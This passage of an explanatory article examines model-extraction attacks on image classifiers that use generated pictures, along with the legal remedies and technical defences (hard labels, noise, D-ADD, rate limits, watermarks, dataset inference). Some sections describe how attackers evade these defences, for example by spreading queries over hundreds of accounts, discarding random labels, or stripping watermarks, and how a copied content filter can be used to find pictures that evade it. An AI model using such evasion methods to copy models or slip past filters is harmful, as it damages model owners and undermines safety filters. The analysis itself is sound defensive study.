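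Removing a model from one hub often didn't make it unavailable, even if it openly advertised a forbidden use. Civitai, the largest source, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that lists models hosted elsewhere and publishes no content policy. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, but it may have been closer to archiving, since CivArchive exists partly to preserve models that other hubs remove, and the number of new prohibited models on Civitai barely changed (451 in April and 446 in May).

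Of the 8,318 such models on CivArchive, 997 were no longer allowed on Civitai but remained available. That is 12% of the CivArchive models but only about 4% of all the models in the study, though the paper's abstract can be read as applying the 12% to all of them. Neither figure gives the chance that a banned model survives, because the study has no count of the models that disappeared completely. The totals are also approximate, because Wang and colleagues counted copies on different hubs separately and classified the models with GPT-5, which agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time.

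Many of the archived files were on Hugging Face, in 942 collections uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face would therefore have a fairly short list to work from if it wanted to remove them. Wang and colleagues also suggest that hubs share digital fingerprints of banned files so that other hubs can easily recognise copies.

This could work against a file that every hub wants to remove. It wouldn't help the bird service, because no hub has a reason to ban a general-purpose generator that people use for many ordinary purposes. Removing it now would also leave existing copies in place.

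### Who could take the attacker to court

An image provider that catches an attacker breaking its terms would have little to sue over, and closing the account is much simpler. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer owns the pictures, so OpenAI would have to sue for breach of contract. The agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberate copying might count as wilful misconduct, but OpenAI would also have to show a loss, even though the customer had paid for every picture.

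In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that AI companies can enforce much of their terms in court. They argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect model weights or generated output, so a company may have nothing to license. US copyright law may also override some contract terms meant to provide the same protection. They expect bans on building competing models to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. At the time, they knew of companies that had suspended accounts, but of none that had gone to court to enforce such terms.

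Generated pictures have weak copyright protection in the United States. The Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt generally isn't enough to make someone the author of the result, so probably nobody owns the copyright in a set of 20,000 generated pictures of frogs. If the customer who made them posts them online, a stranger can train a classifier on them without agreeing to the provider's terms or copying anything that copyright protects.

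The bird service can't enforce the provider's terms either. OpenAI's agreement explicitly gives no rights to third parties, and other companies commonly include similar clauses. So a rule against copying other people's models would help the bird service only if the provider chose to enforce it.

The bird service has a better claim under its own contract with the attacker. It can forbid customers to train models on its answers, as OpenAI does for its services, and it has the account details and a record of every query. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about contracts also apply here, since copyright doesn't protect a label such as "robin". But the company bringing the claim is the one that suffered the loss.

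Trade secret law might give a model's owner some further protection. US federal law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which could include a model's parameters. But it doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper in itself, and an attacker would argue that buying a model's answers and studying them is reverse engineering.

The owner could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which involved a company that sold life-insurance quotes. Anyone could get a single quote from its website, but a rival used software to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that this could still be misappropriation of a trade secret, even though each quote was public. An extraction attack has the same structure, because the attacker buys thousands of answers that are each harmless on their own. The comparison is weaker for an attack that needs only 5,000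 answers, and weaker still if customers are allowed to use those answers as they like.

The owner would also have to show what the attacker gained. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shi and colleagues, 5,000 of the target's answers added less than one percentage point to the substitute's accuracy. A defendant with a similar result could argue that nearly all of the substitute's accuracy came from the pictures and prompts. The owner would have a stronger case claiming that the customer broke the contract than claiming that the customer stole the model.

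### The precedent from language models

The nearest precedent is the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its language model, Claude. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms. It responded mainly by improving its detection, closing accounts and sharing technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

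The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which needn't look unusual for a busy customer. At 670 pictures per account, someone could make 200,000 pictures with about 300 accounts. Limiting each account's volume would therefore do little unless the provider could recognise that the accounts belonged together, perhaps from shared payment details or similar timing.

In other ways, the analogy is poor. Anthropic owned the model the other companies were copying and ran the service they used to copy it. It could read the questions and answers, its terms banned what they were doing, and it stood to lose customers to the resulting models. An image provider whose customer is copying someone else's bird classifier sees only requests for pictures of birds, and is paid to fulfill them.

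The companies in the Claude dispute also needed Claude's answers in particular. Someone who needs pictures of birds can get them from many generators, or from a camera, so closing that person's account does little to stop them. The bird service's position is much more like Anthropic's, because it can see the whole series of queries and an attacker who wants its answers has to query it.

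## What the owner of the target model can do

The bird-identification service is better placed to protect its model than any image provider is. It receives every query, decides what each answer contains, and loses money if someone sells a copy. Its defences can work whichever generator the attacker used, and some also work against attackers who send photographs. It also hears complaints when a defence annoys honest customers, so it has good reason to weigh those complaints against the risk of theft.

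*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, sorts defences by whether the owner inspects or changes the incoming queries, the answers, or a suspect model after its training. It argues that each kind needs its own measure of success, since an owner can detect many queries and the attacker can still end up with a good copy. The same options exist for image classifiers. With generated pictures, though, much of a copy's accuracy can come from the prompts given to the image generator, before the attacker queries the target model.

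### Returning only the top answer

The easiest defence is to return only the predicted class (a hard label). In Shi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, this cut the copy's final accuracy from 88.8% to 81.5%. The copy was already 80.6% accurate before its first query, so hard labels removed about nine-tenths of the accuracy it gained from querying the target.

An attacker can recover most of that by using 200,000 hard labels. This takes forty times as many queries, but at a dollar per thousand, the cost rises from $5 to only $200.

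Hard labels weaken attacks such as DFME the most. They don't hinder Stealix's search for prompts, which uses only the target's top answers, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that hard labels "merely slow down the attack". Changing the target's network design didn't stop Stealix either. Zhuang and colleagues attacked four designs trained on the satellite pictures, and the copies scored between 65.9% and 73.4%.

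Some customers need the scores. A clinic might send every skin picture with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a specialist, which it can't do if the service returns only a label such as "benign". The owner could give scores only to customers it has vetted. That would keep the scores from an anonymous attacker, but not from a competitor that passes the vetting.

### Adding noise to the scores

An owner who wants to keep returning scores can alter them slightly, which researchers call output perturbation. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding random noise with a variance of 0.1 to the scores of their CIFAR-10 classifier.

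| Attack | Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Accuracy of the copy | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| Model extraction | Agreement with the target | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Membership inference | AUC (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructions the target recognised | 60.8% | 58.3% |
| Model inversion | Error in the reconstructions | 0.367 | 0.475 |

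The noise lowered the copy's accuracy by about seven points. It hardly affected membership inference, which was barely better than guessing even without the noise. The target still recognised nearly as many of the reconstructed pictures, but their error rose by 29%, meaning they matched the originals less closely.

A variance of 0.1 is much more noise than it sounds, because it means a standard deviation of 0.32 on scores that run from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.99 and divides the rest among the other nine classes. If each score gets its own independent noise, one of the nine will score above "cat" about 8% of the time. If the top two classes score 0.6 and 0.4, the noise reverses their order about a third of the time.

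Honest customers would get those wrong answers too. Ye and colleagues don't report how accurate the noisy classifier was, but they warn that noise could degrade decisions in medical diagnosis and risk assessment. They say their extraction attack relies only on the target's top answers. If so, most of the damage to the copy presumably came from top answers that the noise had changed, so the defence worked by making the service worse for everyone.

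Other researchers alter the scores but leave the top answer alone, so a customer who only wants a label loses nothing. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *D-ADD* that an attacker can then keep the top answer and discard the scores. The attacker is then no worse off than with hard labels. If customers don't need scores, returning only hard labels is simpler and at least as safe.

### Random labels for suspicious accounts

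D-ADD, the defence that Mei and colleagues propose, gives useless answers only to accounts whose pictures differ too much from the target's training data.

The target turns each picture into a list of features before it chooses a class. After training, the owner calculates the average features of each class, μ_c, and their covariance, Σ_c, which describes how the features vary around that average. For every account, the service then keeps the features of the last N pictures (16 for CIFAR-10). It groups them by the class the target chose and calculates the average, m_c, and covariance, S_c, of each group. The distance for one class is

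d_c = ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_c S_c)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The part before the plus sign measures how far the account's pictures lie from the centre of the class, and the rest measures how differently they are spread. If n_c of the N pictures fall in class c, the account's score is

Σ (n_c / N) d_c.

When the score passes a threshold, the service answers the current query with a random label.

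If an attacker sends CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier has to put a sunflower in one of its ten classes, perhaps "frog", but the sunflower's features will usually lie far from those of real frogs. One such picture is weak evidence of an attack, because honest customers send odd pictures too, but sixteen in a row are stronger evidence.

Mei and colleagues added two protections for honest customers. A new account's record starts full of training pictures, so the service doesn't treat the account as suspicious from its first query. The service also moves each picture's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes it resembles, in proportion to the target's scores. This brings an unusual but clear photograph of a cat closer to the other cats.

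The table shows the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, where random guessing gives 10%. *Knockoff Nets* used 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, and the other two attacks trained their own generator networks.

| Attack | Labels | No defence | Best rival defence tested | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knockoff Nets* | Soft | 87.1% | 68.5% | 12.4% |
| DFME | Soft | 91.1% | 77.3% | 10.5% |
| DFMS | Hard | 89.0% | 80.5% | 10.2% |

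The copies learned almost nothing. The defence needs no retraining and adds less than five milliseconds to each query. The target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures stayed at 94.3%, and the largest loss on any dataset was 0.4 points, on CIFAR-100. (The paper's text puts the worst loss below 0.1%, which doesn't match its own table.)

But those test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, and a real customer's pictures usually don't. Mei and colleagues also measured detection with honest queries from STL-10, a different collection of photographs with nearly the same classes. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of honest queries, the detector missed up to 5.7% of the attack queries, compared with 0.03% when the honest queries came from CIFAR-10. The detector still works well, but at this threshold 5% of honest queries would get random labels, with no warning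 to the customer. A medical service would do better to refuse to answer than to return a random label, even though a refusal reveals the defence.

### Would it stop an attacker with an image generator?

Mei and colleagues didn't test D-ADD on pictures from an image generator. The defence relies on honest customers' pictures resembling the training data more closely than an attacker's do. That is reasonable when the attacker sends pictures of sunflowers to a classifier of cats and lorries, but an attacker with an image generator sends pictures of cats and lorries. Those are more like the STL-10 photographs, which Mei and colleagues want the service to accept, than the sunflower pictures are. The adjustment towards the class centres would also help a clear generated picture of a cat as much as a clear photograph of one.

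Generated pictures tend to be too alike, but the owner would need to keep a record of many more than sixteen pictures for the covariance part of the formula to show this. Sixteen pictures spread over ten classes leave one or two per class. If a class has only one picture, the covariance S_c is zero, and d_c is just the picture's squared distance from the class centre plus a constant.

D-ADD should work better for specialised targets, because riverbank photographs would presumably stand out among satellite pictures. Stealix would be harder for D-ADD to detect, because its better prompts produced pictures whose features were closer to those of the training pictures, which is roughly what D-ADD measures. But Stealix's search depends on truthful answers, so random labels in the early rounds could mislead it.

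Random labels also do less harm to an attacker who knows what each prompt asked for. With ten classes, a random label matches the prompt one time in ten, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers matched it about nine times in ten. The attacker would soon notice and could ignore the labels. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, ignoring them would still leave the attacker with a classifier that is 80.6% accurate, rather than the 10% to 12% in the table.

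Mei and colleagues accept that an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. They estimate that this would take thousands of accounts for attacks with 6 million or 20 million queries. But at sixteen useful answers per account, an attack with 5,000 queries would take just over 300 accounts.

### Spotting generated pictures without a watermark

An owner can also try to recognise generated pictures by their appearance, without the generator provider's help. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, to pick out the generated data, and it caught about half. They don't report its false alarm rate. Their pictures came from a 2023 generator, so a test with current models might give quite different results.

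They play down this defence, saying that their attack is "not highly sensitive" to the number of pictures and that the attacker can always make more. But their CIFAR-10 copy reached 82.3% with 300 generated pictures per class and 71.5% with 150, which suggests that the number matters a good deal. Refusing half the pictures might hurt the copy more than the noise did, at least until the attacker replaced them.

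False alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 5,000 are an attacker's generated pictures and the rest are photographs from ordinary users. If its detector catches half of the generated pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the photographs, it will flag 2,500 generated pictures and 9,950 photographs, so only about one flag in five will be correct.

As with watermarks, judging whole accounts helps a lot, even if the attacker splits the 5,000 pictures among 500 accounts. Suppose every account sends ten pictures, and the owner investigates any account with at least three flagged. If the detector's errors are independent, about one in 9,000 honest accounts and about 95% of attacking accounts would be investigated.

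| What the owner judges | Attack cases flagged | Honest cases flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures | 2,500 | 9,950 | 20% |
| Accounts, if honest customers send only photographs | 473 | 11 | 98% |
| Accounts, if 1% of honest ones send only generated pictures | 473 | 952 | 33% |

The last row shows that relatively few honest customers with generated pictures are enough to make a flag unreliable as a sign of an attack. A better detector wouldn't help, because these customers' pictures really are generated, so even a perfect one would flag 995 honest accounts alongside the attacker's 500. The 98% is also optimistic, because false alarms cluster in particular accounts. For example, a photographer who edits heavily may set off the detector with every picture.

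*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, by comparing batches of queries with a sample of normal traffic. A batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service over a short period. The owner needs no labelled attacks once the detector is running. Pooling accounts could expose an attacker who sends only a picture or two from each, but the owner would know only that something in the pool was unusual and would still have to find out which customers were responsible.

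### Watching for a search in progress

Some detectors look for patterns in an account's queries, regardless of where the pictures came from. PRADA, from 2019, measures the distances between an account's pictures and raises an alarm if those distances don't follow a bell curve. It seems to be a poor defence against attacks that send natural-looking pictures. Mei and colleagues set its threshold to accept 95% of honest queries and found that it missed about 96% of the CIFAR-100 pictures sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier. When Thesia and Suthar tried it against their own attack, which used Stable Diffusion, the attack's success rate fell only from 84.9% to 61.2%.

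Their alternative, HSE, cut the success rate to 21.6% but reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.4%. It combines a vote with a check for movement in one direction. In the vote, several small models, each trained on part of the owner's data, classify every picture, and the service flags the query if too few of them agree with the target. The check uses h_t, the features of an account's picture number t, and v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, the step from the previous picture. HSE averages the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is positive if the steps keep going in the same direction.

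This defence suits the attack by Thesia and Suthar, which uses the target's answers to decide where to search next. Shi and colleagues make all their pictures before the first query, so there is no search to detect. Their plain pictures of cats should also pass the vote more easily than pictures chosen to confuse the target.

Thesia and Suthar are also wrong to expect an average similarity near zero for honest customers. They reason that honest queries are independent of one another, but if the pictures are independent, successive steps tend to point in opposite directions, because each picture's features are added in one step and subtracted in the next. If the features have a total variance of σ², the average dot product of two successive steps is −σ² and the average squared length of a step is 2σ², so the similarity is about −½.

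A ready-made batch of generated pictures in random order would also give about −½, the same as an honest customer's photographs. Someone who uploaded video frames in order might score higher than either and set off the alarm.

### Slowing the attacker down

Rate limits work well against the older data-free attacks. At 1,000 queries a day, an attack with 20 million queries would take one account 55 years, but the 5,000-query attack would take five days. The owner also gets only one chance to notice this attack, because the attacker can keep the pictures and answers and use them to train any number of copies. Zhuang and colleagues point out that an attacker can try new network designs this way without querying the target again.

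*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The puzzles get harder, and take more computing time, as the account's queries reveal more information. The answers stay accurate, which is an advantage over adding noise or returning random labels.

The service estimates what a query reveals using PATE, a method from privacy research in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each picture. It treats a picture as more revealing when the models disagree about it.

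If each puzzle takes ten seconds, one computer would need more than six years to make 20 million queries but only 14 hours to make 5,000. Generating 200,000 pictures at one second each would take longer, about 56 hours. An attacker who uses plain generated pictures might not even get the hard puzzles, because the models will mostly agree about a clear picture of a lorry. Attacks that search for pictures near a decision boundary are more likely to get them.

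### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who couldn't prevent the copying may still want to show that a rival's model is a copy. One method is to watermark the target's answers. The owner makes the target return wrong labels for a few pictures, records them, and later checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong labels.

Suppose the owner falsifies 25 of 5,000 answers from a ten-class model, and the suspect model repeats ten of them. A model that picked at random among the nine wrong labels would repeat ten or more only about once in 5,000 trials, and an independent model would usually give the correct label instead, so ten matches would be strong evidence of copying. However, honest customers would also get one wrong answer in 200.

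An attacker who uses an image generator can remove this mark by comparing each label with the prompt, which someone with unlabelled photographs can't do. If a picture made from "a photo of a lorry" comes back labelled "frog", the attacker can leave it out. Ye and colleagues' attack already discards such pictures, for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

Other methods train the target on a hidden extra task as well as its real one, in the hope that a copy will learn both. Thesia and Suthar note that copying often removes fragile watermarks. A copy that learned nearly everything from prompts would have even less chance to learn the hidden task.

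Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, works without a planted mark. Like membership inference, it relies on models having higher confidence on pictures they trained on, and a copy can inherit some of that confidence through the target's answers. The owner measures how much each private training picture has to change before the suspect model changes its answer, then does the same with similar pictures that the target never trained on. If the training pictures need clearly more change, the suspect model probably learned from them, either directly or through the target.

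The test has little evidence to use if the target contributed as little to the copy as it did to the 5,000-query copy by Shi and colleagues. It is more likely to work for specialised targets, whose labels contribute more to a copy.

Dataset inference could also implicate an innocent company. If the owner trained the target on public photographs, the image generator may have trained on them too. A classifier that the company trained on that generator's pictures might then show faint signs of the owner's data, even though nobody queried the target.

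All of these tests require access to the suspect model. An owner can query a rival's public service, but someone who copied a content filter to find pictures that evade it has no reason to let anyone else use the copy.
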